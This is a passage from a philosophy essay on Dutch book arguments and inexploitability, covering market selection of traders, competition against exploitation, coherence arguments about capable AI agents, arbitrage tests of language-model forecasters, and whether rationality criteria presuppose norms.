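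For example, suppose Carla and Dan start with equal wealth and bet with each other on repeated tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Carla has a credence of 0.6 in heads and Dan has a credence of 0.5. They save the same proportion of their wealth each time and divide the rest between heads and tails according to their credences. Carla's wealth relative to Dan's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 whenever the coin lands heads and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 whenever it lands tails. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, she is about 7.5 times as rich as he is. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, she is over 500 million times as rich.

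But Dan was coherent, since his credences in heads and tails add up to 1. He lost his money because he was wrong about the coin. A trader who claimed credences of 0.66 in heads and 0.44 in tails would be incoherent, but he could still divide his wealth 60 to 40. He would then do as well as Carla, unless somebody made him trade at his stated prices. So the theorem supports a prediction about inaccurate bets, not about incoherent credences. All the traders it covers maximise expected utility, so they are already coherent.

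Accurate beliefs don't guarantee survival either. If Dan saves 99% of his wealth between tosses and Carla saves only 96%, his thrift more than makes up for his mistake, and after the same 1,000 tosses Carla has only about 1/40,000 as much as he does. Blume and Easley find that accurate traders can also lose out when markets are incomplete. If optimists push up the price of an asset, accurate traders may sensibly spend more now and save less, and so gradually lose their share of the wealth. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, add that selection can fail if consumption grows too quickly.

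Kogan, Ross and colleagues show that selection also works without a limit on total resources if there is a limit on how strongly people dislike risking a given share of their wealth. They conclude that the result doesn't extend much further. Massari describes cases where traders with correct beliefs disappear but prices still end up reflecting accurate beliefs, so we can't infer from accurate prices that accurate traders have survived.

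Even a coherent trader with correct beliefs can go bankrupt by taking too much risk. Suppose he cares only about his expected wealth, and somebody offers him even odds on Carla and Dan's coin. He stakes everything on heads every time, because each bet raises his expected wealth by 20%. After ten tosses, his expected wealth is about six times what he started with, but there is a 99.4% chance that he has nothing. A more cautious trader with slightly incoherent credences would probably outlast him.

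Firms face a similar problem. Blume and Easley report a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that a firm maximising the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve of cash. A long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt such a firm, and the firms most likely to survive follow a different policy.

### Does competition protect people from Dutch books?

The prediction assumes that an exploiter will profit from anyone who is exploitable. But exploiters compete with one another. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv 2007) proves that in a competitive market no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, even if her preferences change from day to day.

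Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes a woman who has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. She cares about each later day half as much as about the present one. Today she therefore gives the second and third days equal weight, and she wrongly expects to feel the same tomorrow. Tomorrow she will care twice as much about the second day as about the third.

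| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her food at the start | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| One trader: after today's trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| One trader: after tomorrow's trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| Competing traders: after today's trade | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Competing traders: after tomorrow's trade | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

If there is only one trader, he can take some of her food today in exchange for a more even division of her later food, then take some more tomorrow to undo it. She ends up with less on all three days. If several traders compete, any trader who tries to keep some of her food will lose her business to a rival with a better offer, so she still changes her mind but loses no food.

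This result counts against the prediction. Inconsistent people don't become poorer, because the traders who might exploit them undercut one another. Laibson and Yariv also point out that, for the same reason, the absence of Dutch books doesn't show that people have consistent preferences.

The theorem requires the value of each day's consumption to be separate from that of other days, although *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers an alternative to this condition. The theorem also requires trading to be costless. According to Yariv and Laibson (2004), an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Dutch books become possible when trading has a cost, but only against people who are wrong about how they will behave in the future.

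Competition doesn't prevent every kind of harm. Suppose the woman starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units instead. In a competitive market she ends up with 3, 2 and 1. She still has 6 units in total, so this isn't a Dutch book. But even if she foresees her own behaviour, the outcome is worse by her own standards on each of the three days. Today she would rather have kept the more even division, but she can't stop herself from taking food from the third day when tomorrow comes.

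Firms can also profit from customers who overlook a cost. Suppose an account costs a bank 50 a year to provide, and half its customers don't notice 40 in avoidable fees. Competition pushes the price of the account down to 30, where the bank breaks even. The careless customers pay 70 in total, while the careful ones pay 30 and go to perhaps 5 worth of trouble to avoid the fees. A rival that charged 50 with no hidden fees would have no incentive to explain the fees to the bank's customers, because those who understood would stay with the bank and pay the equivalent of 35.

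Laibson gives the real example of a printer that cost $29.99 but would use about $2,400 of ink over four years of regular use. In one survey, only 3% of printer buyers said they had known the price of ink per page when they bought the printer. This form of exploitation is more familiar than a money pump, but buyers can be exploited this way without being incoherent, just by being wrong about the price of ink.

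### Will capable AI systems look coherent?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, defends a version of the prediction that doesn't need a trader. In essays such as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he argues that incoherent agents waste resources by their own standards. Suppose a hospital that wants to save lives spends 1 million on a treatment that saves one person, but refuses to spend the same amount on a treatment that would save ten. It could save nine more people by moving the money to the second treatment.

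Training or redesigning an agent to get more of what it wants should tend to remove this kind of waste. If humans can spot an inconsistency in an extremely capable agent, the process that made it so capable could probably have found and corrected that inconsistency too. Yudkowsky therefore expects such agents to look coherent to humans, even if they still have flaws that humans can't detect.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objected that this prediction rules out almost nothing. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a coherent agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of that number. But for any behaviour, we can invent a function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which the agent does exactly what it does, and 0 to every other history. A robot that only twitches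 then counts as a perfect maximiser, and so does the agent that pays to swap C for B, B for A and A for C, if it wants to make those swaps.

A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that nobody is going to build an agent that wants only to twitch. Companies train AI systems to complete tasks, and a system that spends its budget going in circles will complete fewer of them. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on how companies train their systems, not on a theorem. It also requires somebody to specify what counts as a loss, because an agent that pays to go in circles is wasteful if only the money matters, but may not be if the swaps matter too.

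The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The theorems that people usually cite don't show that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility will pursue a strategy that is worse by its own standards. In particular, an agent can safely have gaps in its preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Paris plus 10 euros to the Paris holiday alone, but has no preference between either of these and a holiday in Rome. This is a gap rather than ordinary indifference, because if Rome were exactly as good as both Paris options, those two options would have to be as good as each other.

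A trader could try to exploit this by offering the agent Rome for Paris plus 10 euros, and then Paris alone for Rome. If the agent accepts both offers, it loses 10 euros. But it can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse Paris alone and keep Rome, because it has already given up Paris plus 10 euros.

This agent now behaves as if it preferred Rome to Paris, and in any single series of trades it looks coherent. But in another series it might give up Rome plus 10 euros for Paris and then refuse Rome alone, as if it preferred Paris to Rome. No single ranking of the holidays could explain both series, even though the agent never lost anything.

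Thornley's objection works against the strong claim that all capable agents must come to act on one complete ranking of outcomes. It doesn't refute the more modest claim, since the agent needs a rule that stops it from losing 10 euros for nothing. The theorems don't determine whether training would produce such a rule or fill the gaps in the agent's preferences.

### Arbitrage tests of language models

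Language models provide some direct evidence, because researchers can ask them thousands of related questions. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters based on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. They gave most of the forecasters 5,000 sets of related questions, such as a question and its negation, about events after the models' training. They then calculated the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee from the answers.

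The table gives results for five of the ten checks, on questions from prediction markets. The third column shows how often o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, was at least as inconsistent as somebody who gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to a sentence and its negation. The last column gives the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy across the forecasters, where 1 would be perfect. The Brier score, the average of de Finetti's squared penalty, measures inaccuracy.

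| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in different words gets the same answer | 56% | 0.57 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then A is no more probable than B | 27% | 0.51 |
| And/or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 65% | 0.20 |
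| Conditional | A times "B, given A" equals "A and B" | 41% | 0.92 |

The correlation of 0.92 suggests that researchers could judge forecasts about 2028 without waiting until then. The relation was less reliable on a second set of questions, which Paleka and colleagues generated from news articles. The correlation fell to 0.71 for the conditional check and was −0.36 for negation, so forecasters that were more consistent about negation tended to be less accurate. They also note that part of the correlation may exist because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

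They then tried to make one forecaster more coherent. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini a question and some related ones, worked out how an arbitrageur would move the prices, and used the corrected price as its forecast. So if the model gave 0.6 to both a sentence and its negation, the program would answer 0.5. This made the forecaster more consistent on the checks that the program used, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its performance on other checks. Even a forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. These were preliminary experiments with a few versions of one small model, but they suggest that pressure from one class of exploiters mainly removes the weaknesses that those exploiters can use.

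Some of the more recent models that Andrews and Sarkar tested on stock returns were almost perfectly coherent, though others were far from it. The results fit Yudkowsky's expectation that agents can become more coherent as they become more capable, but they don't show that exploitation was the cause. No arbitrageur had been taking money from GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of these models, so its coherence presumably came from training for other purposes.

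The prediction is most credible when a trader with little competition repeatedly exploits the same weakness in somebody who can see the losses and learn from them. The participants in the preference reversal experiments met such a trader, and most of them changed their behavior within a few rounds. Few people meet one outside a laboratory. Traders in a competitive market undercut one another, and no trader is in a position to profit from inconsistent grocery shopping. Somebody predicting which agents will do badly should therefore look more at how accurate their beliefs are, how much they save and how much they risk than at whether a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against them.

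## Does the definition do without norms, or presuppose one?

Capable exploiters are rare, so the threat of ruin is often a poor reason to be inexploitable. Suppose a critic nevertheless tells the agent with the two prices of 0.60 that it ought to change them. There are at least four ways to understand that "ought". On the *engineering view*, the critic is only pointing out that the prices don't suit a certain goal. On the *reductive view*, the critic means that the agent isn't rational, and being rational simply is being inexploitable. On the *conditional view*, the "ought" applies only to agents that care about the losses. On the *presupposition view*, the other three either drop the "ought" or depend on an unstated norm that agents should take the means to their ends.

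### A branch of engineering

W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that philosophers should stop trying to justify science from the outside and instead use psychology to study how people get from sensory stimulation to theories about the world. Jaegwon Kim objected that psychology can explain how people acquire their beliefs but cannot determine whether those beliefs are justified.

Quine replied that he had kept the norms. He called normative epistemology "the technology of truth-seeking" and a branch of engineering. Wrenn (2006), in *Epistemology as Engineering?*, works out what this could mean. A hammer makes a bad wing because of its shape and weight, even if nobody tries to fly with one. Similarly, scanners that track blood flow in the brain are good for finding areas that receive or process signals, but bad for finding areas that send them out. Neuroscientists learned this by measuring blood flow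 and electrical activity at the same time. This advice about how to find things out rests only on a goal and facts about brains.

Coherence fits this pattern even better, because the Dutch book theorem connects coherence to the goal of avoiding Dutch books. A mathematician can prove the theorem without deciding whether that goal is worth having.

Wrenn distinguishes seven versions of Kim's objection and thinks the comparison with engineering answers only four. Those four are fairly crude, since they are all versions of the claim that a scientific theory couldn't evaluate or recommend anything. The other three require more than advice about how to reach a goal. One of Wrenn's examples is the advice that people who want to get the most out of their heroin should take it with friends. This could be as accurate as the same advice about dinner, but only dinner is a goal worth having, and we can't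 learn that from facts about what works. Quine also seems to have assumed that epistemology needs only advice about how to reach a goal. Wrenn can find no argument for this assumption except that Quine's theory couldn't provide any other kind of advice.

Quine's defenders can answer that some goals help people achieve almost anything else they want. Hilary Kornblith argues this about true beliefs. A farmer, a general and a burglar can all use an accurate weather forecast, for example. The answer works less well for inexploitability. Someone who never meets a capable exploiter loses nothing by being exploitable, and an engineer who considered the effort of checking every credence might advise most people not to bother.

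### "Inexploitable, but is it rational?"

On the reductive view, rationality simply is inexploitability, so inexploitability doesn't have to be useful for anything else. Nau and McCardle came close to this view when they wanted to define rationality as the absence of arbitrage.

The best argument for the view compares it with a scientific discovery. Chemists found that water is H₂O, which explained why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does. Nobody now thinks H₂O needs some further property to count as water. Similarly, if calibration, coherence in the limit and trust in one's future beliefs all follow from inexploitability, perhaps inexploitability is what people were vaguely referring to when they praised good reasoners. There would then be no further fact about whether an inexploitable reasoner is rational.

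G. E. Moore's open-question argument is the usual test for claims like this. Moore thought that "good" couldn't stand for any descriptive property, because a person who knows that something has the property can still sensibly ask whether it is good. By contrast, nobody who understands the words would ask whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. It seems sensible to ask whether a reasoner that polynomial-time traders can't exploit is rational, especially if it is a logical inductor that sets every price to 0 for its first billion days.

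This shows that "rational" doesn't mean "inexploitable by polynomial-time traders", but the two terms could still refer to the same property. Somebody who knows no chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is.

The test also can't show that the missing ingredient is a norm, since a question can stay open merely because a precise definition doesn't quite match a vague word. For example, Schnorr understood the question of whether a sequence that fails Martin-Löf's test could still be random, and he thought the answer was yes. But nobody uses "random" to praise a sequence or recommend it. The polynomial-time criterion has mismatches of this kind too, such as rejecting reasoners whose prices are coherent from the start and never change.

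Even if a definition applied to exactly the reasoners that people would call rational after thinking hard about it, it would still make sense to ask whether there is any reason to reason like that. This question is a better test for a missing norm than looking for mismatches, because improving the definition's fit wouldn't answer it. A determined reductionist could still reply that "reason" also stands for some descriptive property that we haven't yet identified.

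Wrenn thinks Moore's argument doesn't apply to epistemology anyway. It may be an open question whether promoting epistemic goals is good, but surely not whether it is *epistemically* good. Similarly, no one would deny that an inexploitable agent is good at resisting exploitation, but only because the claim is so narrow.

A more serious difficulty for the reductive view is that it implies some real disagreements are not disagreements. Suppose one programmer defines "rational" as resistant to exploitation by polynomial-time traders, another defines it by linear-time traders, and they argue about which of two forecasting programs is more rational. If each means only what their definition says, both are right and the argument should end. It probably won't, because a hospital wants to know which program to trust. The programmers could discuss which program suits the hospital's purposes, but then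 they are relying on the engineering view.

### Rules for people who mind losing

De Finetti favoured the conditional view. He explained that his "must" means "one must if one wishes to avoid these particular objective consequences". Elliot (2019), in *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability*, points out that de Finetti made no effort to show that the consequences are bad. It was enough for him that anyone could see they would follow.

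Philippa Foot defended a similar view of morality in a 1972 essay. Kant had separated hypothetical imperatives, such as "leave now if you want to catch the train", from categorical ones, which apply to people regardless of what they want. Foot observed that the rules of etiquette are also stated without an "if", yet someone who doesn't care about etiquette may have no reason to follow them. She suggested that morality might likewise give reasons only to people who care about things like justice and the welfare of others.

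The conditional view is easier to accept for coherence than for morality. Almost everyone dislikes losing money for nothing, so the view explains why the Dutch book argument impresses almost everyone without appealing to mysterious facts about what people must want. If somebody doesn't mind the loss, a follower of de Finetti doesn't have to criticize him.

But Elliot notices that conditional advice of this form can be given for any goal. By the same reasoning, people who want to lose money should be incoherent. De Finetti, however, thought that everybody should be coherent and called probability the logic of science. The conditional view does not imply that a scientist should be coherent if she never bets and nobody will penalise her for her credences.

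Someone can also mind losing money without minding Dutch books in particular. Hájek compares the threat of a Dutch book with the threat of dying painfully in Venice, which you can avoid by never going there. Hardly anyone would cancel a holiday for this reason without asking how likely such a death is. He adds that a sure loss of a penny is better than a 99.9% chance of losing a million dollars. Someone who cares about money therefore has reason to avoid large, likely losses, but the certainty of loss that defines a Dutch book matters much less.

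Even a large and likely loss might be the wrong kind of reason to be coherent. Hájek repeats an example from David Christensen in which the Bayesian Thought Police torture anyone whose credences break the axioms. People there would have an excellent reason to be coherent, but that wouldn't show anything wrong with incoherent credences as a guide to truth. In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001), Christensen objects more generally that Dutch book arguments depend on a link between beliefs and preferences, and that preferences don't clearly belong to epistemology.

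Elliot thinks de Finetti's real answer was that incoherence resembles a contradiction, which is a fault in how somebody has organised their opinions, whatever their goals. With bets, the agent has at least put two values on the same thing. Elliot admits that a contradiction is harder to find when penalties replace bets. An incoherent agent's numbers are further from the truth than they need to be, but so are the beliefs of a man who thinks the Moon is made of cheese, and his beliefs may be consistent. If incoherence is a fault whatever one's goals, the rule against it is also no longer conditional on having a particular goal.

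### The norm behind the "if"

Jean Hampton argued in *The Authority of Reason* (1998) that hypothetical imperatives are not as free of normative commitments as naturalists suppose. Suppose a man wants to keep his money. He knows that a bookmaker will visit tomorrow, that he will have to trade with the bookmaker at the prices he himself has posted, and that posting 0.60 for both rain and no rain will lose him 0.20. He still leaves the prices as they are.

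A psychologist could describe this man completely by reporting what he wants, believes and does. Most of us would add that he is making a mistake. If we mean more than that his prices don't suit his goal, we seem to be assuming that people ought to take the means to their ends, and that norm is unconditional. We could make it conditional by saying that he ought to take the means to his ends if he wants to be effective. But he may not care about being effective either, and he can be just as indifferent to any further condition we add.

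Supporters of the engineering and conditional views can therefore stop at the description, but then Kim was right that they have dropped the question of what anyone should believe. If they instead claim that the man has a reason to change his prices, they accept at least one norm that applies to people whether or not they care about it. The conditional view seems free of norms mainly because hardly anyone disputes this one.

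One way to resist this conclusion is to find the norm in the nature of wanting. Perhaps wanting to keep your money partly consists in tending to do what you think will keep it, so someone who never does this doesn't really want to keep it. Alex Worsnip gives a similar account of incoherence, which Daoust discusses at length in *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality*. On this account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if having them partly consists in being disposed to give up at least one when you see clearly that you have them all. So someone who notices that he has a credence of 0.60 in rain and 0.60 in no rain would find it hard to keep both.

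This may well explain, in purely psychological terms, why incoherence *feels* like a mistake, but it doesn't explain why it is one. A fragile glass is disposed to break when it hits the floor, but if it bounces, it hasn't done anything wrong. Similarly, the man with the bookmaker has a disposition that didn't operate on this occasion. To count that as a failure rather than an exception, we need the norm we were trying to do without. Hampton's argument seems correct to this extent, although people can still say that the man's behaviour is only unusual.

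### Where evaluations enter

An inexploitability criterion leaves room for a value judgement in at least four places. In each, a mathematician can use a descriptive statement without making that judgement, but anyone who wants to treat the result as advice must first make it.

| Decision | Descriptive statement | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a loss | The agent ends up with less money in every outcome | Ending up with less is bad, and matters more than other faults |
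| Which trades the agent must accept | The agent trades at its stated prices | A sensible agent wouldn't just decline |
| Which exploiters to include | The traders run in polynomial time | Losing to these traders is a fault, but losing to faster ones isn't |
| Whether to adopt the criterion | Inexploitable reasoners are calibrated in the long run | Calibration is a good quality in a reasoner |

Whether an agent can rationally be certain of rain depends on which losses the definition rules out. An agent that is certain of rain will pay 1 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains, so it can lose 1 or break even but can't gain. De Finetti's definition allows this because the agent doesn't lose in every outcome. According to Elliot, Alberto Mura thinks somebody with de Finetti's outlook could reasonably treat such a bet as a defect too. That would add a substantial new rule forbidding certainty about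 anything except logical truths. Mura prefers to change the kind of bet so that the rule no longer follows.

With penalties, a different attitude to losses can even leave only one permissible credence. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a bent coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.6 and 0.9. If the chance is c and she states d, her expected penalty under de Finetti's rule is c(1 − c) + (d − c)². If she states 0.75 and the chance is 0.6, her expected penalty is 0.2625. If she states 0.6, it is at most 0.24, and every other number has a higher maximum. So to minimize her worst expected penalty she has to state 0.6, whereas coherence allows any number from 0 to 1. Jon Williamson has argued that anyone who uses de Finetti's penalties would naturally go on to minimize the worst expected penalty. Elliot replies, correctly, that coherence doesn't require this, but de Finetti's followers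 still have to decide which kind of loss to worry about.

Some sure losses are also nothing to worry about. Hájek points out that it can be rational, and even obligatory, to be less than certain that water is H₂O. A chemist who charges 0.99 for a bet that pays 1 if water is H₂O is bound to lose 0.01, because water couldn't have been anything else, but it would be odd to criticise her for keeping an open mind.

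Hájek observes of the requirement to trade that most people rightly think there are no bookmakers nearby waiting to exploit them, and that a theory of credence shouldn't require them to believe otherwise. None of the usual rules for choosing which exploiters count both avoids value judgments and picks out the class that theorists want.

The papers' own wording is good evidence about the last decision. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution" to the problem of reasoning about unproved sentences, so they start from earlier ideas of "good reasoning". If reasoners were almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9, Garrabrant and colleagues would be "suspicious of their reasoning methods". They summarise their criterion informally by saying that a rational reasoner of limited ability "should have beliefs that can't be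 exploited" by an efficient Dutch book strategy. Oesterheld and colleagues call their criterion normative and rely on a "strong normative intuition". They also demonstrate what they call its appeal by deriving "desirable" patterns of behaviour from it.

These phrases don't show that the definitions contain norms. If you deleted every "good", "should" and "desirable" from both papers, all the theorems would still be true. The formal definition of a BRIA mentions only choices, estimates, rewards and tests. But the edited papers would show only that reasoners with one mathematical property also have several others, and readers would have to supply their own reason to prefer such reasoners. The value judgments appear quite openly in the case for adopting the definition.

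### How little avoiding losses settles

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that nearly everything remains undecided even if we accept that it is bad to do something when you are certain an alternative would have been better. They are responding to people who defend a theory of rationality on the grounds that it "wins".

Their argument starts with the theorems, which prove that an agent that avoids such choices behaves *as if* it had some set of probabilities and were maximising expected utility. The theorems don't determine which probabilities, and the agent doesn't have to think in terms of probabilities at all. It could have a range of credences instead of exact ones, reject any plan that looks worse than some alternative by every probability function it takes seriously, then choose one of the remaining plans and stick to it. Whether it made that choice by caution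 or by a moral rule, it would be safe from sure losses.

Clifton and DiGiovanni have a different objection to long-run criteria, among which they include logical induction. Such criteria suit an agent that can try many strategies, see the results and try again. A person deciding how to prevent an AI catastrophe may never see whether the decision worked and may not get a second attempt, so a guarantee about the limit is of little use to that person.

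A good track record doesn't settle the matter either. Trusting your gut may work when you judge people and fail when you pick shares, so past success is evidence about a new problem only if the same causes are still at work. You might defend your views about those causes by saying that such views have usually been right, but then you need to know whether they will keep being right. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles that we accept for reasons other than their performance, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. They write that we accept such principles because "our philosophical conscience can't deny them".

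A reader commented that nobody had ever claimed that avoiding such choices was enough to tell people what to do. That is fair to the main proponents of inexploitability criteria, since neither de Finetti nor Garrabrant and colleagues claimed that theirs covered all of good reasoning. The argument is a problem for people who hope that inexploitability will make other norms unnecessary. Clifton and DiGiovanni also don't think the extra principles have to be objective truths. They think people can reflect on which principles they find most compelling, as they do in ethics, even if in some sense "anything goes".

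### Is there a reason to be coherent?

So far we have assumed that incoherence is a fault and asked only what explains it. Some philosophers deny that it is a separate fault. In Daoust's example, Sam has decisive evidence that Megan is guilty. If he believes that she is innocent, he is ignoring his evidence. If he believes both that she is guilty and that she is innocent, his beliefs also conflict. The dispute is whether Sam has any reason to avoid the conflict, apart from his reasons to follow the evidence.

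Niko Kolodny argues that Sam has no reason to be coherent as such. When Sam decides what to believe about Megan, he should think about fingerprints and witnesses, and the coherence of his beliefs isn't a further consideration. John Broome believes that people do have a reason to be coherent but says he can't explain why. Benno Kiesewetter agrees with Broome that we ought to be rational, but thinks that rationality is responding correctly to the reasons we have. On his view, a person with conflicting attitudes always has at least one that the reasons don't support, so no separate rule against conflict is needed.

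Kiesewetter's idea applies naturally to the agent with the two prices of 0.60. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.6 in rain, the price for no rain is too high, and if it supports 0.5, both prices are. In either case the fault lies in particular prices, and the possibility of a Dutch book shows that at least one is wrong without showing which.

Worsnip has tried to give coherence a role that Kolodny's argument doesn't challenge. He suggests that we should first set aside incoherent combinations of attitudes, then use our reasons to choose among the rest. Similarly, someone planning an evening out should rule out the combination of drinking and driving home before weighing up either one.

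Daoust replies that this is bad advice for imperfect people. Suppose Anna knows that the objective probability of P is 0.6, but a mental quirk keeps her credence in P from falling below 0.8. She can still choose her credence in not-P. The table gives her combined expected penalty for the two credences under de Finetti's rule, calculated with the objective probability.

| Credence in P | Credence in not-P | Expected penalty | Sure loss to a bookmaker |
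|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 (impossible for Anna) | 0.4 | 0.48 | none |

Anna can be coherent only by making her second credence as inaccurate as her first. She should accept the incoherence if she wants to be as accurate as possible, but she may prefer to be coherent if she has to trade with a bookmaker tomorrow. The Dutch book theorem doesn't establish whether accuracy or coherence matters more.

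Anna would have no dilemma if she weren't stuck, and an ideal reasoner would still be coherent. Daoust doesn't deny this, but as a defence it makes coherence a description of perfect reasoners, whom few people are in a position to imitate. *Inquiry under bounds* criticises a picture of rationality in which toddlers and toads face the same demands, however different their minds are. Logical inductors and BRIAs avoid some of this criticism because their definitions allow for limited computing power. But somebody like Anna, who has a particular limitation and a decision to make today, still can't get advice from them.

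### A fallback for the moral sceptic?

People who deny that there are objective moral reasons usually still talk about evidence and rationality. In *The Normative Web* (2007), Terence Cuneo uses this habit to argue for moral facts. In outline, he argues that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts (facts about what people have reason to believe) either, because both kinds would apply to people regardless of what they want, and both seem equally hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world. But there are epistemic facts, he argues, since anyone who denies this presumably thinks we have reason to believe the denial. Therefore there are moral facts too.

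Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument, because it defends one kind of claim by showing that the objection to it applies equally to another kind that is more widely accepted. Inexploitability seems to give the sceptic a reply. She could give up the idea that people have reasons to believe things and use the descriptive criterion instead. She would no longer tell the agent with the two prices of 0.60 that it has reason to change them, only that a bookmaker could take 0.20 from it.

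Christopher Cowie, who defends the sceptic against Cuneo, also looks for a difference between the two cases. He argued in 2014 that the argument's premises are in tension. Roughly, the more certain we are that epistemic facts exist while moral facts are in doubt, the more we should suspect that the two are different kinds of fact. He has since developed the view that judgements about evidence needn't involve the sort of reason that makes moral facts suspicious. For example, "the fingerprints make it likely that Megan is guilty" might be a claim about probability, which doesn't by itself require anyone to believe anything.

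However, inexploitability is a rather weak substitute for evidence. A sceptic about morality normally holds that the evidence for evolution is strong and that people who reject it are reasoning badly. But a coherent creationist with suitable starting credences can see the same fossils and still reject evolution without exposing himself to a Dutch book. To criticise him, the sceptic needs a view about which starting credences are reasonable, and a betting criterion doesn't provide one. Cowie's approach may do better if he can explain, without appealing to reasons, what makes one body of evidence support a claim more strongly than another.

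The sceptic also has to decide what to do about means and ends. If Hampton is right, a consistent sceptic can't tell the man who shrugged at the bookmaker that he has a reason to change his prices. She can only predict that he will lose 0.20 and dislike what he is doing. She must also treat her own arguments as things that may change people's minds, not as things people ought to accept. This is consistent, because an argument can persuade somebody who has no duty to be persuaded. In practice she may not miss the stronger language very often, because people often act on a prediction without asking whether they have a reason to, as engineers usually do when they hear that a bridge will collapse.

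If she finds that too austere, she could accept one norm, that people should take the means to their ends, and reject all the others. She could then say most of what people want to say about the man and his prices. But she would be accepting a norm that applies to people whether or not they care about it, so she could no longer reject moral norms simply because they apply in this way.

She might instead follow Clifton and DiGiovanni and treat principles of rationality as those she finds compelling on reflection. She could then call the man irrational without believing in objective norms. But she could also call a cruel act wrong on the same basis, so rationality would have no advantage over morality.
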